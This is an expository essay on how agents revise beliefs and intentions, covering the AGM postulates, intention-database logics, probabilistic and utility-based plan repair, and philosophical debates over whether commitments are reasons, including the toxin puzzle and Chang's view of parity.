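When the household robot gives up its trip to the shop, it has to work out what else in its plan to change. It may have planned to cook with the ingredients, or put off the cleaning to make time for the trip. Most formal theories of plan repair build on an older theory about revising beliefs, because someone who discovers that a belief is wrong similarly has to reconsider everything they inferred from it.

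### Revising three beliefs

Suppose the robot believes three things:

1. It is Tuesday.
2. If it is Tuesday, the shop is open.
3. There is money in the housekeeping tin.

The agent then finds the shop shut. It has to give up either the belief that it is Tuesday or the rule about Tuesdays, but it seems to have no reason to change its mind about the money.

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of conditions for rational changes of belief, called the AGM postulates. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated them in 1991 as six conditions. Let ψ be a single statement of everything the agent believes, φ the new information, and ψ ∘ φ the agent's beliefs afterwards.

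- R1: ψ ∘ φ implies φ. The robot accepts that the shop is shut.
- R2: If φ is consistent with ψ, then ψ ∘ φ is equivalent to ψ ∧ φ. If the robot had learned only that it was raining, it would have added this to its beliefs and changed nothing else.
- R3: If φ is consistent, so is ψ ∘ φ.
- R4: Wording makes no difference. "The shop is shut" and "the shop is not open" have the same effect.
- R5 and R6: If χ is consistent with ψ ∘ φ, then learning φ and χ together has the same result as learning φ and then adding χ. Suppose the robot sees that the shop is shut and concludes that it is not Tuesday. If someone had told it both things at once, it should have ended up with the same beliefs.

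It is easier to see what these conditions amount to by looking at possible worlds. The robot's beliefs are all true only if it is Tuesday, the shop is open and there is money in the tin. The shop is shut in four other combinations:

| Is it Tuesday? | Is there money in the tin? | What the robot would have to give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The rule about Tuesdays |
| No | Yes | The belief that it is Tuesday |
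| Yes | No | The rule and the belief about the money |
| No | No | The beliefs about Tuesday and the money |

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a revision method satisfies all six conditions exactly when it selects the closest worlds. The agent's beliefs determine a ranking of worlds by closeness, with ties allowed. The worlds that fit its present beliefs tie for first place, ahead of all others. When the agent learns φ, it finds the closest worlds in which φ is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

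The theorem does not determine the ranking. If the robot measures closeness by how many simple facts change, the first row is closest, because only the shop is different, and the robot gives up its rule about Tuesdays. If it trusts the rule more than its calendar, it ranks the second row closest and concludes that it is not Tuesday. If it ranks the two rows equally, it gives up both the rule and the belief that it is Tuesday, but still believes there is money in the tin.

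The postulates even allow the robot to rank all four rows equally, in which case finding a shop shut would make it drop its belief about the money. "Minimal change" therefore means only the smallest change according to some ranking, and that change can be large if the ranking is poor.

### Intentions as entries in a database

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham proposed storing beliefs and intentions in a pair of databases. A planner decides what the agent should do and passes its decisions to the databases, which must stay consistent, both separately and together. An intention is an action with a time attached, like a diary entry. Shoham later worked with Jacob Banks and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely on a calendar application, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015. Van Zee and colleagues report that he sees a direct link between the 2009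 paper and Timeful's success.

A simple database of this kind runs into a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. Dudley sees that Nell is tied to a railway track and a train is coming, so he plans to rescue her. Once the plan is in his database, he believes that Nell will be safe. He concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and deletes the plan. Then he believes she is in danger again and has to start over.

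The solution is to separate two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs are about how the world is and what the agent could do in it, and they don't depend on what the agent decides. Weak beliefs are those that follow from the strong ones if the agent does everything it intends. Dudley strongly believes that Nell will die if nobody helps her, and weakly believes that she will be safe because he intends to rescue her. His reason for the rescue is the strong belief, so he keeps the plan.

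Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published a formal version of the database view in 2010, with postulates for revising beliefs and intentions together. They required at least one possible course of events to satisfy the preconditions of all the intended actions. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues showed in 2015 that this requirement was too weak and that the logic's axioms were incomplete.

The weakness is that the test can accept intentions the robot cannot carry out together. Suppose the robot has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment, but not both, and it intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1. If it stays at home at time 0, it has enough money for food at time 0 and still has enough for equipment at time 1. Both preconditions hold on this course of events, so the intentions pass the test.

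### A robot with money for one purchase

Van Zee and colleagues' 2020 system solves this problem by giving whole sequences of actions their own preconditions. The robot can meet the preconditions for buying food and for buying equipment individually without meeting the precondition for the sequence of buying food and then equipment.

The system treats an intended action's results differently from its preconditions. A robot that intends to buy food at time 0 weakly believes that it will have food at time 1, so it can plan to cook. It doesn't have to believe that it has enough money, as long as it doesn't believe that it lacks the money. Van Zee and colleagues compare this with a researcher who intends to present a paper at a conference next year. The researcher shouldn't infer from this intention that the conference will accept the paper, but should drop the intention if the conference rejects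 it.

This lets an agent make plans before it has settled the details, but you would then weakly believe that you will present the paper without believing that the conference will accept it, even though you can't present it otherwise. Van Zee and colleagues similarly ask whether someone who expects to be in Paris tomorrow should also believe that there are still train tickets. They compare this puzzle to the problem of presupposition in linguistics, which is also hard.

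If SB is the set of strong beliefs and *I* the set of intentions, the weak beliefs are

WB(SB, *I*) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(*a*)ₜ : (*a*, *t*) ∈ *I*})

where Cn means "everything that follows from", and do(*a*)ₜ means that the agent does *a* at time *t*. The agent can intend at most one action at each time.

The test for coherence is whether the agent could carry out all its intentions, as far as it knows. If the robot intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, the test uses the statement

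Cohere(*I*) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(food, *x*, equip)₀

Here ◇₀ means "on some course of events possible at time 0", and ⋁ₓ means "for at least one action *x*". So the statement means that the robot could buy food, take some action at time 1, and then buy equipment. The robot's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs are consistent with this statement. This test is lenient, because the less the robot knows, the more it can coherently intend. For example, a robot that knows nothing about its finances could coherently plan to buy almost anything.

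### Revising beliefs first and intentions second

A change can bring a new belief, a new intention or both. The robot revises its strong beliefs first, by the AGM postulates, and ignores its intentions while doing so. This prevents wishful thinking, since wanting to buy food is no evidence that there is money for it. It then revises its intentions to fit the new beliefs. If *I* is the set of old intentions, *i* the new intention and *I*′ the result, the postulates are:

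- P1: *I*′ is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
- P2: If *i* alone is coherent with those beliefs, *I*′ includes *i*.
- P3: If *i* and all of *I* are coherent together, *I*′ includes all of them.
- P4: *I*′ includes nothing that was not in *I* or the new intention *i*.
- P5: The agent could not add back anything it has dropped without becoming incoherent.

Suppose the robot intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and then adopts the intention to buy equipment at time 1. P2 requires it to keep the new intention, because it can afford the equipment if it buys nothing else. It must drop cooking because it can do only one thing at time 1, and it must drop buying food because it cannot afford both purchases. The only possible revised plan is to buy equipment at time 1. The robot's strong beliefs have not changed, but it no longer weakly believes that it will have food.

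This resembles the failure of the first version of Bobby, which dropped its current task whenever somebody gave it a new one. Van Zee and colleagues follow the AGM tradition in assuming that the decision whether to accept the new intention has already been made outside their system. The system therefore needs a separate test for reconsideration, such as the filter override, because P2 would be harmful without one.

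A new belief can also force the robot to drop an intention. Suppose it intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and believes it can afford both. To work out what the robot should believe after bad news, van Zee and colleagues use the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's method of ranking possibilities. The robot believes that one of the possibilities with rank 0 is true, and possibilities with higher ranks are less plausible. When it learns something, it lowers the ranks of all the possibilities that fit the news by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them has rank 0. It adds 1 to the ranks of the others.

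| What the robot can afford | Original rank | Rank after it learns it cannot afford both | Rank if it then learns it can afford both after all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either, but not both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 3 |

After the bad news, the robot believes it can afford either purchase but not both. The postulates allow it to keep either intention. Van Zee and colleagues break the tie by adding a rule to keep the intention scheduled for the earlier time, so the robot buys food and drops its intention to buy the equipment.

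The last column of the table, which extends their example, shows a difference between beliefs and intentions. When the robot learns that it can afford both, its ranking returns exactly to its original state. But the intention to buy equipment does not return, because by P4 the database can keep only current intentions and the new one. The planner would have to detect that the purchase is possible again and propose it again.

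The repaired plan can also depend on whether an agent handles changes together or one at a time. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If it makes both changes at once, it keeps the dentist and adds the film. If it revises its beliefs first, it might choose to keep the meal and drop the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, and the agent has cancelled its dental appointment unnecessarily. An agent that expects more news shortly might therefore do well to wait before repairing its plan.

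Van Zee and colleagues prove a counterpart to Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem. A method of joint revision satisfies all the postulates exactly when a ranking of worlds gives the new beliefs and a selection function gives the new intentions. The theorem covers only events up to some fixed time, because a single finite statement cannot generally express beliefs about an endless future. The result about beliefs is informative because it shows that six abstract conditions amount to ranking worlds by closeness. The result about intentions adds much less, since the conditions on the selection function correspond one by one to P1–P5 and so don't explain how an agent should select.

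### Paying for a purchase by robbing a bank

Van Zee and colleagues also discuss an unwelcome result, which they credit to their reviewers. The robot intends to buy food at time 0 and then adopts the intention to buy equipment at time 2. It doesn't have enough money for both, but it could rob a bank at time 1. The two intentions are therefore coherent, and by P3 the robot must keep both. If robbery is the only way to get the money, the robot's weak beliefs imply that it will rob a bank, although it never decided to.

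Van Zee and colleagues fix this by giving the robot a strong belief that it will never rob a bank. Intending both purchases is then incoherent, and they say the robot will now reject the new intention. But this seems to conflict with P2, since the robot can afford the equipment if it doesn't buy food. Under their postulates, it should accept the new intention and drop the intention to buy food.

The remedy also treats actions the robot is unwilling to take as actions it can't take. The robot *could* rob a bank, but won't because it shouldn't. Van Zee and colleagues suggest that the designer can remove actions the robot should never take from the list of available actions. That works for bank robbery, but not for something that is acceptable only in an emergency, such as spending the household's savings. A robot with Horty's default rules could treat such actions as possible but usually wrong,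 and leave them out of its plans unless a stronger reason applied.

### Recording reasons and assumptions

Another problem is that the database does not contain the robot's reasons. In an example from Van Zee and colleagues, a robot plans to cook dinner because it assumes friends are coming, and should drop the plan when it learns that they are not. Their coherence test alone does not make the robot drop the plan, because it can still buy and cook the food after the friends cancel. A designer could make the friends' arrival a precondition of cooking, but then the robot could not cook for the household on any other night.

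A better solution is to store the reasons for each commitment and the assumptions behind it. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a similar approach for beliefs, called a "truth maintenance system", which records what justifies each belief so that a program can find everything affected when a justification fails.

For plans, this record is a network. Dinner might require both ingredients and a free kitchen, while either a shopping trip or a delivery would provide the ingredients. The shopping trip assumes that the shop is open, and so does the robot's plan to post a parcel at the shop's counter. The robot can then follow two rules:

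- If an assumption turns out to be false, reopen every commitment that depends on it.
- If a commitment has to go but the reason for it still holds, look for another way to satisfy that reason.

Suppose the shop closes early. The robot reconsiders its plans for both the shopping trip and the parcel, since they depend on the same assumption. It still needs ingredients, so it orders a delivery. If the guests cancel instead, it reconsiders its plans for the dinner and the shopping, but not for the parcel.

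These rules improve on the postulates, which only allow the robot to drop old intentions and add the one it has just adopted. They also let the robot follow the links from whatever has changed, instead of going through all its reasons to work out its obligations from scratch after every change. The dependence runs only one way, so if the robot gives up its trip because a neighbour offers to do the shopping, it should not conclude that the shop is shut.

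The drawback is that the network contains only the assumptions somebody has recorded. The second version of Bobby reached the store too late because a bridge was open, and a designer might easily forget to list "the bridge will be down". If more assumptions were recorded, the robot would catch more problems, but it would have to monitor every assumption.

Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left goals out of their system. They accept that information about goals would let an agent replace an intention instead of just discarding it. But a database that finds replacements does part of the planner's work and has some of the same difficulties, including the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged.

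### Plans that will probably work

A plan can pass van Zee and colleagues' coherence test even if it is unlikely to succeed. In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to Markov decision processes (MDPs), where actions have uncertain results. They count an agent's intentions as coherent if, in some MDP that fits its beliefs, a policy achieves them all with a probability greater than θ, a threshold the designer chooses.

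In their example, Theo has $5 and intends to see an obscure band tomorrow. A ticket costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90% chance of getting into the concert. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that the venue will send him a free ticket. He now also intends to buy a $5 drink tomorrow.

Theo can do both only if he gets a free ticket. With θ at 0, that possibility is enough for coherence, and he keeps both intentions. With θ at 0.05, it isn't enough. He drops the concert because the new intention has priority. He would also drop the concert if he had no plans for a drink but learned that the band had become famous overnight, leaving at most a 1% chance of a ticket at the office.

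The threshold affects Theo's weak beliefs too. If he intends to go to the concert and θ is 0.05, he believes he will have spent his $5. If θ is 0, he doesn't believe this, since he might get in free.

Requiring a minimum probability of success is more sensible than requiring only that success be possible, but a single threshold doesn't account for what is at stake. A 4% chance of finding a parking space and a 4% chance of saving someone's life both fall below a threshold of 0.05, yet an agent might reasonably plan to attempt the rescue.

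Intentions can also become incoherent just by accumulating. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the robot has six intentions, each with an independent 90% chance of success. It has a 53% chance of achieving all six, so they are coherent. A seventh intention of the same kind reduces the chance to 48%, and the robot has to give one up although nothing has gone wrong with any of them. A designer could avoid this by setting θ low, but that would allow more plans like Theo's hope for a free ticket.

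Motamed and colleagues also describe a way to compute repairs. The designer lists weaker and weaker versions of what the agent intends, and the agent keeps the first one that is coherent with its new intention. The household robot's list might begin with "buy fresh ingredients at 2pm and cook at 6pm", continue with "cook something at 6pm" and end with "have some food on the table by 7pm". If a new task takes up the early afternoon, the robot can still cook at 6pm with what is in the cupboard. It keeps a weaker form of its old intention, whereas van Zee and colleagues' robot can only keep an intention or drop it.

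They prove that any method satisfying their postulates, one of which limits the number of levels in the ranking, is equivalent to following a list like this. As with closeness, the postulates do not determine what should be on the list. The agent can always find out whether its intentions are coherent, but the computation may be slow, and the known procedure may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Bratman and colleagues wanted a quick compatibility filter, which could not work this way.

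### Choosing the best way to continue

A different approach is to choose repairs by their benefit. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) requires an agent's intentions to be feasible and consistent, and not to aim at anything it has already achieved. The agent must also choose the set of intentions with the greatest benefit, which is the value of the goals they achieve minus the cost of the actions. If several sets are equally good, it chooses the one closest to its existing intentions.

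In the 2021 thesis *GROVE*, Leask objects that this model does not represent the order of actions and assumes that carrying out one intention never affects whether another is feasible. For example, the robot with money for only one purchase can afford either food or equipment, so a model that checks each purchase separately would let it intend to buy both.

In Leask's own model, also called GROVE, the agent has a set of plans for each goal, and some steps of a plan may be goals with plans of their own. It repeats four steps:

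1. It works out every way of achieving each goal, down to individual actions.
2. It combines these into possible schedules for some or all of its goals. It rejects any schedule in which one action destroys the conditions for a later one.
3. It finds the schedules it can continue from where it is now, and ranks the remaining actions by preference.
4. It carries out the first action of a top-ranked continuation, then updates its beliefs and goals.

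Leask illustrates the problem with a Mars rover collecting rocks. On its way to one rock, it sees another that looks interesting. It has to consider whether the trailer has room, and whether collecting the new rock would mean leaving another behind. If the rock turns out to be the tip of a boulder, no feasible continuation of the plan includes it, and the rover drops it. Later a rock slips off the trailer into the collection bin. The rover has achieved its goal by accident, so it can skip the remaining steps. The rover should pick up any other rock that falls on the ground again, if it can.

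GROVE also preserves useful work. Leask borrows an example from Singh, in which a cafeteria agent has orders for a coffee and a tea. It has just picked up a cup when the customer cancels the coffee. It should use the cup for the tea. The agent does this because it stores a history of its actions and looks for schedules that continue from them. If it has already poured the coffee, it can ignore the wasted steps when looking for a continuation.

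The agent ranks only the actions that remain, so past effort matters only if it reduces the work still to do. This avoids the sunk-cost fallacy, since the agent will abandon a half-finished task if starting another would be better. It also provides some stability, because a nearly finished task needs less further work.

It is less clear whether this is commitment in Bratman's sense. In GROVE, an intention is a goal that the agent achieves in every top-ranked continuation. The agent recalculates these continuations after every action, and even a slight improvement in the ranking makes it switch. As Leask points out, its intentions are stable if nothing changes. But if two plans are almost equally good and their estimated costs keep changing, the agent could switch back and forth between them, like the cautious agents in Tileworld.

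The amount of computation also grows quickly as plans are added. An agent can interleave two five-action plans in 252 orders and three in 756,756, even before it considers different ways of achieving each goal. Leask therefore proposes a bounded version that looks at only a sample of the possible schedules, and gives conditions under which it will choose a rational one. This makes the computation manageable, but the agent may miss the best repair.

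### Which repair to choose

Suppose the robot intends to buy cleaning equipment at time 0, buy food at time 1 and cook at time 2, and then learns that it can't afford both purchases. It can keep the equipment and give up the meal, or keep the meal and give up the equipment. Both repairs satisfy P1–P5. The postulate against dropping intentions unnecessarily requires only that the robot could not add anything back after the repair, which is true in either case. It therefore doesn't favour keeping the meal, although that would save two of the three intentions.

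The postulates protect existing intentions without considering their value. Van Zee and colleagues' tie-breaking rule would have the robot keep the equipment because that purchase comes first, which seems wrong if guests are coming to dinner. If the robot chose by benefit, as in the model of Grant and colleagues, it would keep the dinner whenever that was worth more than the equipment after costs. But this rule has the opposite problem of giving existing intentions almost no protection. The robot would rearrange the whole afternoon for a slightly better result, because closeness to its old plan would only break ties.

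A designer could combine the two by subtracting a penalty from a repair's value for each commitment it breaks. If dinner were worth 10 and the equipment 3, the robot would keep the dinner. If two repairs were worth 10 and 10.1, it would choose the one that broke fewer commitments, provided the penalty exceeded 0.1. The penalty is similar to a threshold for reconsideration, except that the robot applies it to a whole plan after deliberating.

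The right penalty for breaking a commitment depends on what else the change would affect. If a robot that plans to cook dinner has already bought the food, or arranged its other tasks around the dinner, it is easy to see what would be lost by changing the plan. If other agents share the plan, they may have to agree to the repair. It is less clear whether a penalty should apply when the robot has bought nothing, nobody is relying on it and rearranging its plan would take no effort. The only possible reason to keep the dinner plan, besides the dinner's value, is then that the robot had already decided to cook it.

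## Whether a commitment is itself a reason to act

Suppose the household robot has decided to cook dinner but finds that a delivery would be slightly better, and it could still switch without making anyone worse off. If its decision to cook itself counts in favour of cooking, the robot has some reason to carry on. Otherwise, carrying on looks like inertia. Bratman (2016) asks why giving plans a special stability is not "a kind of bad faith".

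People tend to think that something has gone wrong when someone doesn't carry out an intention. Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, gives the example of deciding to phone a colleague the next day and then not phoning. The simplest explanation is that the decision gave the person a reason to phone, which they then ignored. Verbeek defends a version of this explanation, but most philosophers reject it because of an objection Bratman raised in 1987.

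### Bootstrapping

The bootstrapping objection is that if a commitment is itself a reason to act, agents can create reasons just by making decisions. Suppose a delivery is worth 6 to the household and cooking is worth 5, but the robot adds up the benefits wrongly and decides to cook. If its intention is a further reason, worth 2, the reasons for cooking now total 7, and the robot ought to cook just because it mistakenly decided to.

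Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, gives a version in which the agent makes no mistake. You have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention is a reason, nothing opposes it, so you now *ought* to do what you were free not to do before you decided. Broome finds it incredible that anyone could create a reason out of nothing in this way. Other philosophers use examples of wicked intentions. If intentions are reasons, someone who decides to poison a rich uncle for the inheritance thereby gains a reason to poison him.

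Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, replies that most of these examples involve intentions that are defective because they come from malice, weakness or bad reasoning, so they don't show that no intention can be a reason. Smith also argues that there can be reasons to act wrongly. Someone with a duty to rush a gunman still has a strong reason to run away, which is why we admire people who don't run. To the objection that intentions would create reasons from nothing, Smith replies that loving a person seems to give us reasons we would otherwise lack, and that it is an open question whether intending is similar. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, likewise argues that every version of Broome's objection fails.

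Smith's reply shows that the objection is weaker than its popularity suggests, but it also implies that intentions rarely make a difference as reasons. If the robot deliberated well, the other reasons already favoured its choice. The intention would add a reason that mattered only if the options were tied or circumstances changed afterwards. In the second case, that reason would work like the penalty a designer might put on breaking a commitment during plan repair, and someone would have to set and justify its size.

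### Coherence without new reasons

Broome thinks that rational requirements apply to combinations of attitudes. If you intend to cook and believe that you must buy food to do it, rationality requires you either to intend to buy food or to stop intending to cook. The requirement doesn't favour either option, so the poisoner can satisfy it by giving up the murder, and has no reason to buy the poison.

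Requiring coherence at each moment avoids bootstrapping and explains what is wrong with one way of failing to phone the colleague. A caller who still intends to phone at noon, knows that it is noon and does nothing is incoherent. But a caller who drops the intention at one minute to noon is coherent, and so is a robot that cancels and readopts its dinner plan every five minutes. Verbeek counts such fickleness as a failing too, and the requirement does not cover it.

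Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be coherent as such. On his view, when someone's intentions conflict, their reasons fail to support at least one of them, and this lack of support is the real fault. Joseph Raz similarly called the special authority of our ends a myth.

This is harder to accept when the reasons support two options equally. A robot might set out for the northern of two equally good shops, turn round halfway, then turn round again. It had sufficient reason to go to either shop. Kolodny can say that it also had a reason not to waste the afternoon, which seems right, but this reason explains the fault only when a robot loses something by changing course. The robot at the start of this section loses nothing by changing course. Both Broome and Kolodny would let it order the delivery, provided it really gives up the plan to cook.

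### Bratman's two levels

Bratman also denies that intentions are ordinary reasons, which get their force from what the agent wants and believes. He calls intentions "framework reasons" because they settle which options an agent considers. Their authority comes from the usefulness of planning as a whole.

Rosie, the repair robot, was right to ignore a slightly better spare tube when comparing the two would have delayed important work. Agents mostly make such decisions by habit, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results, including how much they help an agent coordinate with others. His justification therefore has two levels, in which good results justify the habit and the habit justifies sticking to a plan in a particular case, even when switching would have been slightly better.

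Moral theories with the same structure face a well-known difficulty, which Bratman calls Smart's Problem after the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. A rule utilitarian holds that we should follow the rules with the best consequences, and one such rule is to keep promises. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would plainly do more good. If you accept the rule only because of its consequences, keeping the promise anyway seems superstitious, and Smart called this "rule-worship".

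Bratman limits where these habits apply, so that agents don't follow them blindly. If it is obvious to an agent that it would do better to reconsider, even after weighing the drawbacks of doing so, then it must reconsider, unless it has some special reason to distrust its own judgement. The robot may therefore carry on cooking if it hasn't noticed the advantage of a delivery, or if the advantage is too small to be worth thinking about. But once it clearly sees that switching is better and has no drawbacks, its earlier decision is no reason to refuse.

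Bratman later thought that the benefits of planning do not fully explain why plans have authority in a particular case. As Smith describes his newer argument, keeping one's means in line with one's ends is part of governing oneself. We have reason to govern ourselves, so we sometimes have a reason to take the means to what we intend. Smith points out that this allows a kind of bootstrapping after all. The argument also depends on the agent having a reason to be self-governing, which is plausible for a person but much less clear for a household robot.

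### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton agrees with the critics that forming an intention "surely cannot give one a reason", in a passage Smith quotes. But he thinks it can be rational not to reconsider an intention. He describes weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, whereas many philosophers describe it as acting against one's better judgement.

The difference matters when temptation changes a person's judgement. Suppose a woman resolves at noon to stop after one glass of wine, knowing that by ten o'clock a second will seem worth it. If she deliberates at ten, she will weigh her reasons as they seem to her then, and pour the second glass. Telling herself that she has an extra reason to abstain may not help, because she can find that reason too weak, so it is safer not to deliberate. Bratman can reach the same result, because the woman has good grounds to distrust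 her judgement at ten o'clock.

Holton's approach fits cases of temptation better than any view that weighs the intention as a reason alongside others. It still needs an account of when refusing to reconsider is reasonable, since someone can cling to a foolish resolution in exactly the same way. Once a person does start to deliberate, wisely or not, the approach provides no guidance beyond the ordinary reasons for and against acting.

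### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which these views have different implications. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. You will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You keep the money whether or not you then drink it.

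Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of this illness. The possible results are then:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, you are $10,000 better off not drinking, whether or not you have the money. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. Planning to intend it now and change your mind later does not work, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis, hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a pledge to give your fortune to a political party you detest.

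Kavka concludes that you probably can't win the prize. It gives you a strong reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to *drink* it, and you can only form an intention based on reasons for the act itself. Similarly, you can't believe something just because you would benefit from believing it.

Edward McClennen disagrees and treats the puzzle as a coordination problem between the person you are tonight and the person you will be tomorrow. A "resolute chooser" adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out, even though they would decide otherwise if they chose afresh in the afternoon. Nobody who sees the situation clearly can reach the top right-hand cell, so the choice is between $990,000 and nothing. The resolute chooser takes the $990,000 and accepts being ill for the afternoon.

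David Gauthier reached a similar answer by a slightly different test. Mintoff's *How can intentions make actions rational* describes the test as counting a commitment rational if you expect acting on it to make your life go better than it would have gone with no commitment. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. The test is narrower than the rule that you should carry out whatever plan it was best to adopt. Suppose you threaten to sue a neighbour over a hedge, at ruinous cost to both of you, because the threat will almost certainly work. If the threat fails, suing would leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so under Gauthier's test you may drop it, while under the broader rule you must sue.

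Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies the principle behind such answers: if it is rational to intend an action in certain circumstances, and those circumstances arise, it is rational to perform it. The principle usually holds because what makes an intention rational is usually the value of the action. In the toxin puzzle the value comes from having the intention, and Levy argues that this doesn't make it rational to drink the toxin. Calling the intention a promise to yourself doesn't help, because you made it to get rich, you are now rich, and nobody loses anything if you release yourself from it. Levy accepts that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later, but the later act remains irrational.

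The other views also give advice, which for Broome, Kolodny and Holton one has to work out from their general positions:

| View | In the afternoon | What this means at midnight | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kavka | Don't drink | You can't form the intention | $0 |
| Broome and Kolodny | Drop any intention to drink | You foresee this, so you can't form it | $0 |
| Bratman | Reconsider, since not drinking is obviously better | The same | $0 |
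| Holton | Drink if you never reopen the question | You can form it only if you trust yourself not to reopen it | $990,000 or $0 |
| McClennen and Gauthier | Drink | You can form it | $990,000 |

Ending up with the money doesn't show that someone has the better theory, because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind. A billionaire could equally pay people to believe that the earth is flat, which would make the belief profitable but not true. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) modelled the case mathematically and found the model's recommended course of action irrational, which he took as a lesson about the limits of such models. The puzzle does show that the best sort of agent to be may differ from one that always does what is best at the time. People have only limited control over which sort of agent they are, whereas designers of machines have much more control over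 which sort they build.

### Why machines might be more resolute

This is the background to Bratman's 1992 conjecture that artificial planners may do better without his restriction on habits. The restriction is meant for reflective agents, who want to justify both their general habits and their current actions. Such an agent would be in an awkward position if it followed a habit only because of its good results while seeing that the results in this case were bad. An engineer designing a planner doesn't face this problem and can work out which strategy does best over the long run and build it in without the restriction, even if that strategy includes drinking toxins.

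The brain scanner is fanciful, but people can sometimes inspect a robot's program. Suppose a supplier will send the robot ingredients worth 10 before receiving payment of 6, but only after checking that the robot's program will pay. A robot that reconsiders everything on delivery would find it better to keep the money, leaving aside any obligation to pay. The supplier would foresee this and send nothing. A resolute robot would pay and come out 4 ahead.

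Bratman leaves open whether a good design would include a general escape clause requiring the machine to reconsider whenever that is obviously best. On the unrestricted view, the answer depends only on results. The conjecture also seems to assume a planner that does not examine its own design. A machine that could examine why it has a rule and rewrite it would be a reflective agent in the relevant sense, and Smart's Problem would arise for it too.

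### Options on a par

So far the agent has had better reasons for one option than for another. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that a commitment can create a reason when the other reasons do not settle the matter. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, begins with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. Her "small-improvement argument" goes like this:

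1. Neither the sorbet nor the pie tastes better to you.
2. The pie with a little whipped cream tastes better than the pie without.
3. The pie with cream still does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, anything better than the pie would be better than the sorbet. So they are not equally good.

None of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between the two pleasures. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this, because you are the authority on how things taste to you. The lack of a common unit isn't enough to explain it either, because a lifetime's achievement and a slice of pie also lack one, and we can still tell which contributes more to a good life.

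Chang has an older argument that such options can still be compared, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) retell in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. So we can compare sculptors with composers. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which is parity. Two options are on a par if there is a real difference in value between them that favours neither. They are typically very different in kind but roughly as good overall, like careers in law and philosophy.

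Many philosophers accept the first three steps but not the conclusion. Broome thinks such comparisons are indeterminate, so there is no fact about which option is better. Chang objects that we could then settle a hard choice by arbitrarily making our terms more precise, which seems a frivolous way to choose a career. This objection has some force for important choices like that one, but very little for minor ones, such as choosing a dessert.

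If two options are equally good, it is rational to *pick* one, as the robot does with its two shops. Repeated picking is riskier when options are on a par. Someone might swap a slice of pie and cream for the sorbet, and then swap the sorbet for a plain slice of pie. Each swap looks permissible because the new dessert is no worse than the one it replaces, but the person ends up with a worse dessert than at the start. Some kind of constancy would prevent this, and Broome thinks coherence among the agent's intentions is enough to supply it, without any new reason.

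### Creating a reason by committing

Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. "Given" reasons come from facts about the options, such as a lawyer's salary. "Will-based" reasons come from the agent, who creates them by committing to some feature of an option. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the financial security of law. Security was already a given reason to choose law, and her commitment makes it a will-based reason too, so she may now have most reason to become a lawyer. Someone else might commit to the excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher.

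Instead of committing, one can *drift* into law because it pleases one's parents or is the easiest path. Chang considers drifting rational, since it goes against none of the given reasons, but a drifter creates no new reason.

The restriction to parity protects the view from the worst cases of bootstrapping. The poisoner's options are not on a par, so committing to the inheritance creates no new reason. Nor can the robot that added up wrongly make its mistake correct by committing to it. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, nevertheless offers a new version of the objection that he also aims at this limited view. Someone might understandably still be uneasy, because the view implies that once a student commits to law, philosophy becomes a worse choice for her than law, though nothing about either career has changed.

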